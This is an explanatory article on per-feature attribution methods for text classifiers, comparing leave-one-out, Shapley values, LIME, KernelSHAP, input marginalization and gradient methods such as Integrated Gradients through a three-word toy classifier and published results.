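# Attribution-based explanations of text classifiers: how per-feature weights rank the inputs behind a prediction

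## What a per-feature weight says about a classification

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam for email, positive and negative for film reviews, or toxic and acceptable for forum comments. Many are now neural networks, which output a label and a probability without explaining either. Attribution methods try to explain the prediction for one text and one class by assigning each piece of the input a weight, a number meant to measure how much that piece influenced the prediction. People then sort the weights and interpret the top-ranked pieces as the cause of the decision, often to check whether a classifier depends on something it should ignore. Whether that interpretation is justified depends partly on how the classifier computes its prediction from the words.

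### From words to a probability

A neural classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes BERT, a widely used neural network with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens that accepts up to 512 tokens at a time. BERT represents each token by 768 numbers and has 12 layers and about 100 million parameters. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector using the vectors of all the others, so by the last layer the vector for "bad" reflects the whole sentence. An output layer then turns one of the resulting vectors, usually that of a special marker at the start of the text, into one raw score per class.

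These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to 1:

P(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

where z_k is the logit of class k and K the number of classes. With two classes only the difference between the logits matters. If the negative class stays at 0, a positive-class logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, a logit of 1 means 73%, and a logit of 3 means 95%. The curve flattens towards the ends: going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, going from 3 to 4 only about three.

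Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the most common form of attribution for text as a vector of scores, a = (a_1, …, a_n), with one real number for each of the n input tokens. Sorting the scores ranks the tokens, though sorting by signed weight and sorting by magnitude can give different rankings when some words oppose the prediction. The explanation is post-hoc, meaning that it is computed after training without changing the model. It is also local, meaning that it concerns one prediction, whereas a global explanation summarises many. Local and global importance can differ, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?*. For example, a rare word can determine how the model classifies the one review that contains it but have no effect on other predictions.

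Attribution methods usually explain the logit, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) define attribution that way in their taxonomy of methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. One reason is that contributions that add up on the logit do not add up on the probability, because the curve from logit to probability flattens. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) had another reason when they generated images to represent a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, which was that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. Ribeiro and colleagues, however, explain the probability.

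### The linear case

Attribution needs no special method when the classifier is linear. In a bag-of-words classifier the features are word counts, with word order ignored, and training fixes one coefficient per word. The logit is

z = b + w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n

where x_i is the count of word i, w_i its coefficient and b a constant. Word i contributes w_i·x_i. Delete one "great" and the logit falls by exactly the coefficient of "great", in any review, whatever else the review contains. The contributions and the constant add up to the logit with nothing left over.

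Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, work through a film review with six hand-made features in place of individual words. Multiplying their values by their coefficients gives this account of the positive-class logit:

| Feature | Value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from a positive list | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Words from a negative list | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
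| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains "!" | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |
| Constant | | | 0.1 |
| **Logit** | | | **0.83** |

The probability of "positive" comes to 0.70. Ranking the features by coefficient would be misleading here, because a coefficient describes the model in general rather than a feature's contribution to this review. The exclamation mark has a fairly large coefficient but contributes nothing, because the review has none, and length has the second-smallest coefficient but the third-largest contribution.

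Each contribution is also specific to one class. When Jurafsky and Martin extend the example to three classes, the exclamation mark gets a coefficient of 3.5 for positive, 3.1 for negative and −5.3 for neutral. An explanation of the label "positive" could therefore rank the mark near the top, even though it mainly helps to rule out neutral and hardly helps to tell positive from negative.

Even in a linear model, a feature's contribution is measured relative to a baseline, an input chosen to represent "no information". The table uses a baseline of zero for each feature. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices as an all-zeros input, the average input, samples from the training data, or a structured stand-in such as a paraphrase of the sentence. With a baseline value x′_i, the contribution of a linear feature becomes w_i·(x_i − x′_i). Suppose the average review has four words from the positive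 list. Measured against that average, the three in this review contribute 2.5 × (3 − 4) = −2.5, where the table has +7.5. Both figures are correct, because the review has fewer positive words than the average review but more than an empty one.

A neural network offers no such table. BERT stores an embedding for "bad", but after the first layer the vector in that position already contains material from the neighbouring words, and the same word ends up with a different vector in every context. Nowhere among the 100 million parameters is there a coefficient of "bad" to look up. Simonyan and colleagues made the general point about image classifiers: in a linear model the size of a coefficient shows how much a pixel matters, but the class score of a deep network is so far from linear that the reasoning does not carry over. They fell back on a linear approximation that holds only near the image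 in question. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) puts the difficulty in a formula:

f(x) = R_1(x) + … + R_d(x) + higher-order terms

Here each R_i is the share of one of the d features. The shares explain the output only in part, because the higher-order terms, which involve several features jointly, are typically not zero. These terms vanish for some networks, such as those built from simple piecewise-linear units without constants, but not for BERT, which has attention layers.

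### Three words and an interaction

A classifier small enough to write out in full shows where the trouble comes from. Its input is the text "not bad, fun". It records only whether each of the three words is present (1) or absent (0), and it computes the positive-class logit as

2·fun − 2·bad + 3·(not·bad)

"Fun" counts in favour, "bad" counts against, and "not" has no effect unless "bad" is there too, in which case the pair adds 3. The negative class stays at 0, and the baseline is the empty text. Three words allow eight combinations:

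| Words present | Logit | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 50% |
| fun | 2 | 88% |
| bad | −2 | 12% |
| not | 0 | 50% |
| fun, bad | 0 | 50% |
| fun, not | 2 | 88% |
| not, bad | 1 | 73% |
| not, bad, fun | 3 | 95% |

The full text has a logit of 3 and the empty text has a logit of 0, so the words' weights must add up to 3. "Fun" adds 2 whichever other words are present, so its weight is 2, and "not" and "bad" share the remaining 1. "Bad" lowers the logit by 2 when "not" is absent and raises it by 1 when "not" is present.

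The weight for "bad" depends on how much of the 3-point bonus it receives. If the negation gets the whole bonus, "bad" has a weight of −2. If "bad" gets the whole bonus, its weight is +1, which matches the fact that deleting it from the full text lowers the score by one point. Splitting the bonus between the two words puts "bad" somewhere in between, possibly at zero. We already have the full formula and it doesn't determine the split, so inspecting the model more closely won't determine it either. Any method that returns a single number for "bad" therefore needs its own rule for dividing the joint term.

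Such joint terms are common in language. Jurafsky and Martin give negation as their example of features that interact. Even a hand-written rule that counts "love" as positive has to check for a "don't" in front of it. Judging whether a sentence is grammatical, another standard classification task, depends even more on combinations of words. Dive into Deep Learning's *Fine-Tuning BERT for Sequence-Level and Token-Level Applications* gives the ungrammatical example "I should studying", in which neither "should" nor "studying" is wrong by itself.

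One solution is to score pairs of tokens as well as single ones. Sun describes explanations in the form of a matrix with an entry for every pair. For the toy classifier, such a matrix would be exact, with entries of 2 for "fun", −2 for "bad", and 3 for "not" with "bad". But a text of 512 tokens has 130,816 pairs, and Sun notes that isolated pairs often make little sense to a reader. A list of pairs also doesn't rank individual words, which is what most users asked for. Single-token weights remain the usual form, and they rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it, and the toy classifier's term for "not" with "bad" violates it.

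### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg's larger complaint is that researchers confuse an explanation's faithfulness with its plausibility, although it can have either without the other. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing people find it.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) took beer reviews, discarded the ratings and labeled each review positive or negative at random. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones, so that only the articles carried information about the label. A network trained on these texts reached over 97% accuracy, whereas without the articles it could only have guessed at even odds. If a ranking put "best" at the top for a positive-labeled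 review that calls the beer one of the best its writer ever had, most readers would accept it. But the ranking would be wrong about the model, which needed the articles to reach that accuracy.

The network's attention weights, which many people have read as importance scores, were not much better than that imaginary ranking. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the weight, with an average of 10.3% over eleven training runs. The network applies attention to vectors that already include information from neighbouring words, so the weight on a nearby word may carry part of an article's signal. Even so, anyone who uses the weights to rank words will misidentify which ones matter most.

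Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out texts. Their method LIME, which fits a small linear model around one prediction, listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the words behind a decision. These words have nothing to do with religion, but they plausibly explain the classifier's behavior, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The list was useful because its odd words pointed to a defect in the data that was not apparent from the accuracy figure.

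Asking people whether a ranking looks right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful, and neither can comparing it with words that annotators have marked as important. Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to studies that measure whether explanations help people do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would perform better, even though the highlights would not show how it reached its predictions. Sun accordingly treats utility, or usefulness to the reader, as a third property to measure separately. A judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than one who sees no explanation, because the judge will mistake it for the model's actual reasons.

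An explanation probably can't be perfectly faithful, because it simplifies, and on some inputs the simplification will fail. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and to find out for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. Measuring by degree suits rankings, because a ranking can have the right word in first place and be worthless from tenth place down. Anyone who sorts weights therefore needs to know how a method computes them, including how it divides a joint term like the 3 for "not bad", and how to combine them for a phrase or a whole document. They also need to check the ranking against a model that, unlike the toy model, is too complex to write out on one line.

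## Computing weights by removing words

The most direct way to measure a word's effect on a prediction is to remove the word, run the classifier again and see how the output changes. This requires no access to the classifier's parameters, so it works even for a model available only as an online service. But a text of n words has 2^n combinations of present and absent words, so someone has to choose which of them to run. They also have to decide how to turn the outputs into one weight per word and what to put in place of a removed word.

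### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes each word from the full text in turn:

a_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Here f is the classifier's output, such as the positive-class logit. The toy classifier from the previous section computes 2·fun − 2·bad + 3·(not·bad), which gives "not bad, fun" a logit of 3. Removing "fun" lowers the logit to 1, removing "not" lowers it to 0, and removing "bad" lowers it to 2. The weights are therefore 2 for "fun", 3 for "not" and 1 for "bad".

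These weights sum to 6, although the full text scores only 3 points more than the empty one. Leave-one-out therefore lacks completeness, the property that the weights add up to the output minus the baseline output. The sum is too high because removing either "not" or "bad" loses the whole 3-point bonus, which then counts in full towards both weights. Leave-one-out also gives redundant words too little weight. If a classifier gives a logit of 1 to any text containing "great" or "superb", and a review contains both, removing either one leaves the logit unchanged, so both get a weight of 0 even though the score depends entirely on them.

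Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to pre-BERT sentiment classifiers. They scored each word by the relative change in the negative log-probability of the correct label when the word is removed, averaged over the test sentences that contain it. In their most accurate network, "masterpiece" scored highest, at 104. Some words scored below zero in particular sentences because the network did better without them. For example, "bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which annotators had labeled very positive. Scores have no upper limit but cannot fall below −1, because removing a word can at best bring the negative log-probability down to zero. Sorting such scores by magnitude would therefore push nearly all the words that count against the correct label down the list.

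### Shapley values

Leave-one-out tests every word in a single context, the full text minus that word. Shapley values average over all contexts. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. For a text, the words are the employees and the classifier's output is the profit:

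φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that excludes word i, and |S| is the number of words in the set. The fraction looks forbidding but has a simple meaning. Start from the empty text and add the words one at a time in a random order (each word returns to its own position, so only the order of adding varies). The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S are already there when word i arrives. The Shapley value is therefore the average change at the moment of arrival, and three words allow six orders:

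| Order of adding | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" | Change from "fun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, fun | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| not, fun, bad | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| fun, not, bad | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| bad, not, fun | +3 | −2 | +2 |
| bad, fun, not | +3 | −2 | +2 |
| fun, bad, not | +3 | −2 | +2 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **−0.5** | **2** |

Every row adds up to 3, so the averages do too. The bonus goes to whichever of "not" and "bad" is added second, so each word gets half of it on average over all the orders.

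"Bad" now has a weight of −0.5, compared with +1 under leave-one-out. Both weights are correct. Deleting "bad" from this text lowers the score by 1, but adding it lowers the score by 0.5 on average, because in half of the orders "not" is still missing. A user who wants to know how to edit the review needs the first number, while one who wants to divide the score of 3 among the words needs something like the second. Someone who sees only a bar chart with "bad" in red or green can't tell which of the two it shows.

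Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized Shapley values for explaining classifiers under the name SHAP. They list three properties that weights should have. Local accuracy is their term for completeness. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a weight of zero. Consistency means that if a word adds at least as much in a second model as in a first, whichever other words are present, its weight in the second must not be lower. Leave-one-out has the last two properties but lacks local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee showed that, for a fixed way of removing words, only Shapley values have all three.

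### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues applied to the newsgroup classifier, arrives at its linear model in four steps:

1. Make thinned copies of the text by drawing at random how many words to remove, and then which ones.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight according to its similarity to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the presence or absence of each word. Its coefficients are the attributions.

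In symbols, LIME looks for the coefficients w that minimize

Σ_z π(z) · [ f(z) − (w_0 + w_1·z_1 + … + w_n·z_n) ]²

where z_i is 1 if the copy z contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, and π(z) is the copy's similarity weight, known as the kernel.

Suppose we use each of the toy classifier's eight combinations once, with equal weights. Each coefficient is then the average logit with the word minus the average logit without it. This gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for "bad", 1.5 for "not" and 2 for "fun", the same as their Shapley values. The intercept w_0 is −0.75. The coefficients match the Shapley values because the toy classifier has no joint term of three or more words; the two methods would divide such a term differently. The linear model is off by 0.75 on all eight logits, because a sum of separate word weights can't reproduce the bonus. For the full text, it predicts 2.25 instead of 3. The LIME software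 reports a measure of fit, R², with each explanation, and here it would be 0.74. A low R² means that the coefficients summarize the classifier badly even near this text.

Actual LIME explanations don't weight the copies equally. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, show that a copy's weight depends only on how many of the d distinct words are gone. With s words removed, it is

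π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

The bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default (the software writes it as 25). With this setting, a copy missing a third of the words has a weight of 0.76, one missing half has 0.50, and an empty one has 0.0003. The term "local" is therefore loose, because a copy missing half its words still counts half as much as a nearly complete one.

The kernel can change the ranking. Applied to the toy classifier's logit, LIME's default sampling and kernel give about 1.8 for "not", 1.5 for "fun" and −0.2 for "bad", so "not" ranks above "fun". The copies missing exactly one word have the most influence, and of these only the copy without "fun" keeps the bonus. The regression therefore counts part of the lost bonus against "fun", even though "fun" doesn't affect the bonus. This case is extreme because the text has only three words, but Mardaoui and Garreau observed something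 similar on a real text, where the coefficient of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) compared five bandwidths on film reviews, and LIME's faithfulness score ranged from 67 at a bandwidth of 15 to 79 at 20, with 74 at the default. On hate-speech posts, the scores for the same five bandwidths differed by less than three points.

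LIME also limits the explanation to K words, because few people can make sense of hundreds of coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues selected K words with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, then refitted the model with only those words. The current software adds words one by one if K is at most six. For larger K, it fits all the words and keeps those with the largest weights. In both cases, it sorts the final list by magnitude. With K = 2 and equal weights, the toy explanation would contain "fun" and "not" but omit "bad", which had a negative weight.

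Other settings vary by library. The standard text version of LIME runs the classifier on 5,000 copies of the text and removes all occurrences of a word together, so a review that contains "good" ten times has one weight for "good". DIANNA's *lime_text* also uses 5,000 copies and reports weights for ten words. Interpreto uses 100 copies, removes each word with a probability of one half, and explains the logit, whereas the original explains the probability. Two analysts who report LIME weights for the same prediction may therefore have computed rather different quantities.

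### KernelSHAP and the cost of long texts

Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression yields exact Shapley values if one drops the limit on the number of words and uses a different kernel:

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

Here k is the number of words present and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. For a text of 15 words, a copy with one word or 14 words has a weight of 1/15, and a copy with seven has 1/25,740. Nearly empty copies count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME's kernel gives nearly empty copies almost no weight. The formula gives the empty and the full text infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the classifier's output exactly on both. On the toy classifier, this moves the intercept from −0.75 to 0 and guarantees that the weights sum to 3.

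The exact calculation runs the classifier on all 2^n combinations of words, which is more than a million runs for a twenty-word text. The general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method probably exists. KernelSHAP therefore draws a moderate number of combinations at random, with probabilities that follow the kernel, and solves the regression for those. Another estimator draws random orders, adds the words one by one as in the table above, and averages the results. Both methods give approximate weights that vary slightly between runs on the same text, so words with similar weights can swap places in the ranking.

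The number of samples needed depends on the number of features. Chen and colleagues compared estimators on tabular data, using tree-based models whose exact Shapley values they could compute. A version of KernelSHAP that pairs every sampled combination with its complement converged fastest with 10 and with 79 features. With 280 features, it converged more slowly than estimators that use more of their samples on the features whose effect varies most. Adding 100 features with no effect to the smallest dataset also slowed convergence. The same problem could affect long documents, which probably contain many words that hardly affect the prediction. LIME has a similar difficulty. Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee of stable coefficients requires a sample size that grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, though this is a worst-case bound and fewer samples may be enough in practice.

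For a 50-word review, leave-one-out takes 51 runs of the classifier and LIME's default takes 5,000. One way to avoid so many runs is to train a second network that predicts the weights directly. FastSHAP, one of the methods in Chen and colleagues' survey, does this for Shapley values. In *PLEX*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) trained such a network on the internal vectors of a language model, cutting the time per explanation by two orders of magnitude and the computation by four orders of magnitude. These reductions apply only after training, and the network can only be as faithful as the importance scores it learned from.

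### What stands in for a removed word

Removing a word is straightforward for the toy classifier, which registers only whether each word is present. BERT reads words in sequence, so deleting one shifts everything after it, and keeping the later words in place requires a substitute. LIME implementations either delete the word or replace it with a placeholder for unknown words, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME variants. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) defines removal as replacement with this placeholder in its mathematical analysis of LIME. The SHAP library uses the mask token, a special symbol from BERT's training, or an ellipsis if the model has no such token. It can also collapse a run of masked words into a single mask.

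All of these produce texts unlike anything in the classifier's training data. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which their classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.979. When they replaced the second comma with the padding token, which normally fills out short texts, the probability fell to 0.890. On their log-odds scale, the comma would get a weight of about 2.5, which would make it look like a word of praise. But classifiers tend to be less confident on out-of-distribution inputs, so the drop may reflect the strangeness of the padding token more than any contribution from the comma. Kim and colleagues left the mask token out of their comparison because a classifier never encounters it while learning to classify. That objection also applies to SHAP's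 default for text.

Their remedy, input marginalization, averages over the words that could plausibly have stood in the position:

p(y | x without i) = Σ_w p(y | x with w in position i) · p(w | x without i)

BERT supplies the second factor, the probability of each candidate word w given the rest of the sentence. The weight of word i is the log-odds of class y for the original sentence minus the log-odds of this average. Replacing the comma with "not" would lower the probability of "positive" to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so it hardly affects the result. Running the classifier on all 30,000 vocabulary entries for every position would be too slow, so Kim and colleagues skip candidates with a probability below 0.00001.

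Kim and colleagues tested input marginalization on film-review sentences in which annotators had marked the sentiment of individual words. Over 500 explanations, neutral words had an average weight of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with zero erasure, the older practice of substituting the padding token. The drop of more than two thirds suggests that much of the weight on neutral words came from the substitute. It isn't conclusive, because a classifier may really use a word that people consider neutral, as the beer-review classifier used "a" and "the". Kim and colleagues also replaced the top-ranked words step by step, and the prediction collapsed sooner with their ranking. However, the replacements in this test also came from BERT, which favors input marginalization because it uses the same replacements.

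Plausible replacements change what a weight means. Suppose BERT fills the blank in "___ bad, fun" with "not" half of the time and otherwise with words that the toy classifier ignores. The average logit after removal is then 1.5, not 0, and the leave-one-out weight of "not" falls from 3 to 1.5, below that of "fun". The classifier relies on "not" as much as before, but the weight is lower because BERT can partly predict the word from its neighbors.

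When a method removes several words at once, as SHAP does, words that the classifier doesn't use can gain weight in a similar way, because their presence helps to guess the missing ones. Chen and colleagues describe a model of mortality risk that didn't use body mass index as an input. The index still appeared highly important in Shapley values computed with realistic replacements, since it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. Replacements drawn without regard to the remaining features avoid this but produce unrealistic inputs. That drawback may be acceptable to someone who wants to know which words the classifier's computation uses. Realistic replacements are more useful for finding out what information the prediction depends on, for example whether it depends on a person's sex through correlated words.

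### Removal with large language models

Large language models have entered this work both as the models to explain and as the source of replacement words. *LIME-LLM*, by Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps in LIME's thinned copies, so that the classifier never has to judge a fragment such as "movie bad". It needs only 20 copies per text. In half of them the language model fills the gaps so as to preserve the predicted label, and in the other half so as to change it. Mihaila and colleagues explained the predictions of BERT classifiers for 150 texts and measured how well each ranking separated the words that annotators had marked as important from the rest. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a random ranking:

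| Task | LIME | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.510 | 0.681 |
| Hate speech | 0.336 | 0.627 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.255 | 0.598 |

These scores measure plausibility, not whether the weights reflect what the classifier computed. The language model can identify words that carry sentiment and is instructed to flip the label, so some of the agreement with annotators may come from the language model rather than the classifier. When Mihaila and colleagues replaced Claude with GPT-4.1, the score for film reviews dropped from 0.681 to 0.578 with no change to the classifier. Standard LIME's score of 0.255 is also odd, because noise from broken sentences would pull it towards 0.5. Such a low score suggests a systematic effect that ranked the marked words near the bottom.

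An earlier variant, LLiMe, had a language model paraphrase the whole text. Mihaila and colleagues object that a paraphrase changes wording, syntax and tone together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one word. In their tests, LLiMe also failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hate-speech posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

If a model generates text, one can treat its next token as the predicted class. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) replaces a random 30% of the input with words suggested by RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and records how far the probability of the predicted token falls. The larger the fall, the more it raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers those of the others. This repeats until the model can still predict the token after the low-scoring part of the input is replaced. A softmax then makes all the scores positive,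 so they can't show that a word opposed the prediction. On six GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, all small and old by now, ReAGent beat seven other methods in more than half of the faithfulness comparisons.

The appendix to *ReAGent* reports that using random vocabulary words instead of RoBERTa's fluent replacements raised one of the two faithfulness scores on all six models and the other on four. The random words required thousands of rounds, compared with a few hundred at most for RoBERTa's, so by these measures fluent replacements mainly saved time. However, the scores are computed by blanking out parts of the input, so they may favor weights computed from similarly unnatural texts.

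More recent work extends removal to whole responses. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probability of a response given the full prompt with its probability when one prompt token could be any token in the vocabulary. The prompt keeps its length, as in input marginalization. *TokenShapley* (2025) computes Shapley values for single tokens without random sampling, but they are exact only for a nearest-neighbor model that stands in for the language model. Shapley values also require a single number to divide among the inputs, such as a classifier's logit, and a free-form answer has no obvious equivalent. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) concludes that Shapley values still lack a well-founded theory for open-ended generation.

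## Computing weights from gradients and internal signals

Removal methods rerun the classifier for every altered text. Anyone with access to a network's parameters can avoid most of those runs by using internal quantities such as gradients, attention weights and activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next). Computing a weight for every token then takes between one and a few hundred passes through the network.

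### Gradients and contributions

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Because a word can't change slightly, gradient methods use its embedding, a vector of numbers that can. In BERT-base, the gradient of a logit with respect to one token's embedding is a vector of 768 rates of change, one for each number in the embedding. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes these vectors for all tokens in a single backward pass from the output to the input. Ranking the tokens requires reducing each vector to one number, and different ways of doing this can give different rankings.

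In a linear model, a feature's gradient is its coefficient, and the film review's features ranked differently by coefficient than by contribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the two measures serve different purposes. Gradients show which input to change to move the output, while contributions show how much each input added to the present output.

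Gradient times input turns the gradient into an estimate of a contribution by multiplying each number in the embedding by its rate of change and adding the products:

a_i = Σ_d x_{i,d} · ∂f/∂x_{i,d}

Here x_{i,d} is the d-th number in the embedding of token i. The result estimates how far the logit would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant. The estimate is exact for a linear model because its gradient is constant.

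The toy classifier, 2·fun − 2·bad + 3·(not·bad), represents each word with one number instead of a vector. For the full text "not bad, fun", the gradient is 2 for "fun", −2 + 3·not = 1 for "bad", and 3·bad = 3 for "not". Every input equals 1, so these gradients are also the weights, and they match the leave-one-out weights. They match because the logit changes linearly as one word goes from 1 to 0 with the others fixed, so the gradient at the full text predicts the whole change. The weights also share leave-one-out's defect of summing to 6 instead of 3.

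This match depends on how the network computes the joint term. If the network used 3·not²·bad, all eight texts would keep their logits, because squaring changes neither 0 nor 1, and leave-one-out would return the same weights. But the gradient for "not" would double to 6. Gradients depend on how the function behaves between the inputs that represent actual texts, and two classifiers that agree on every text can differ there.

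### Saturation

A network's output often stops changing once the input contains enough evidence, which is called saturation. The classifier in the earlier example gives a logit of 1 to any text with "great" or "superb". A network could compute this as the smaller of 1 and great + superb, where each word's value is 1 if present and 0 if absent. When both words are present, the sum is 2, so a slight change in either value leaves the output at 1. Gradient times input therefore gives both words a weight of 0, as leave-one-out does. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje use a network of this kind in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) to argue that a feature can matter even where its gradient is zero.

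A weight can also jump when the output hardly changes. For a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10), gradient times input gives x a weight of 0 when x is just below 10. When x is just above 10, it gives x a weight of about 10 and the constant a weight of −10, although the output is still close to 0.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid both problems by averaging the gradient over a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x. Their method, Integrated Gradients, defines the weight of an input as

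a_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For a token, the formula applies to each number in the embedding.

For the toy classifier and the empty text as baseline, every word has the value α at each point on the path. The integrals are short enough to write out:

| Word | Gradient on the path | Integral from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
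| not | 3α | 1.5 |
| bad | −2 + 3α | −0.5 |
| fun | 2 | 2 |

The weights sum to 3, the logit of the full text minus that of the empty text. Integrated Gradients has this completeness property for almost any neural network, because the small changes along a path add up to the total change. It also handles saturation. Along the path to a text with "great" and "superb", both gradients are 1 until α reaches one half and 0 afterwards, so each word gets a weight of 0.5.

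The three toy weights equal the Shapley values. To see why, suppose each of the other words is present with probability α. Adding "bad" then lowers the logit by 2 with probability 1 − α and raises it by 1 with probability α, so the expected change is −2 + 3α, which is the gradient in the table. According to a theorem by Guillermo Owen, which *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates, averaging this expected change over all values of α gives the Shapley value.

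The theorem applies to a function whose values between texts are such probability-weighted averages. The toy formula meets this condition because it is multilinear, meaning that it contains only products of different words. Nothing requires real networks to meet it. If the formula's product term were 3·not²·bad, Integrated Gradients would give 2 to "not" and −1 to "bad", while their Shapley values would stay at 1.5 and −0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues offer another counterexample, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with x_1 = 1, x_2 = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients credits x_1 with the entire output because x_1 is smaller all along the path, whereas Shapley values split the credit equally. The researchers consider the choice somewhat subjective.

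Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, prove that the match extends to some functions that are not multilinear, but they call the joint terms it covers "still quite special". In general, Integrated Gradients corresponds instead to the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing rule from economics, as Sarpong and Commey also point out. A path other than the straight line would give different weights that are just as complete. The original argument that the straight line is the only suitable choice had gaps, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give four corrected versions.

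Users have to choose the baseline and the number of steps. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros because, they argue, training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. They acknowledge that no valid text has such an embedding. The points along the path aren't texts either, since half of the vector for "bad" is not the vector of any word. The method therefore relies on out-of-distribution inputs, as removal does. Sundararajan and colleagues also advise checking that the baseline's score is near zero, because otherwise the weights explain how the prediction differs from the baseline's score rather than the prediction itself.

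Software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. With 20 steps, each using the gradient at its far end, the toy weights are 1.575 for "not", −0.425 for "bad" and 2 for "fun". They sum to 3.15, an error of 5%. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to keep the error within 5% on most networks, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Because of completeness, users can check whether the weights add up to the difference in output, and increase the number of steps if they don't. This check detects numerical errors but can't show whether the baseline was badly chosen.

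For one classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, "how many" ranked high for numeric answers, as expected. But "charles" ranked high for yes-or-no answers, which suggests that the classifier had learned a chance correlation in its training data.

### DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

Two other methods send the output back through the network layer by layer, with rules that replace the gradient. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, works with differences from a baseline, which they call the reference:

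1. Run the network on the text and on the reference, and record how much each unit's activation differs between the two.
2. Start at the output with the full difference in the logit.
3. At a weighted sum, give each input its coefficient times its own difference.
4. At a unit with a single input, multiply by the ratio of the output difference to the input difference. This is the Rescale rule.
5. Multiply these factors along every route back to a word and add up the routes.

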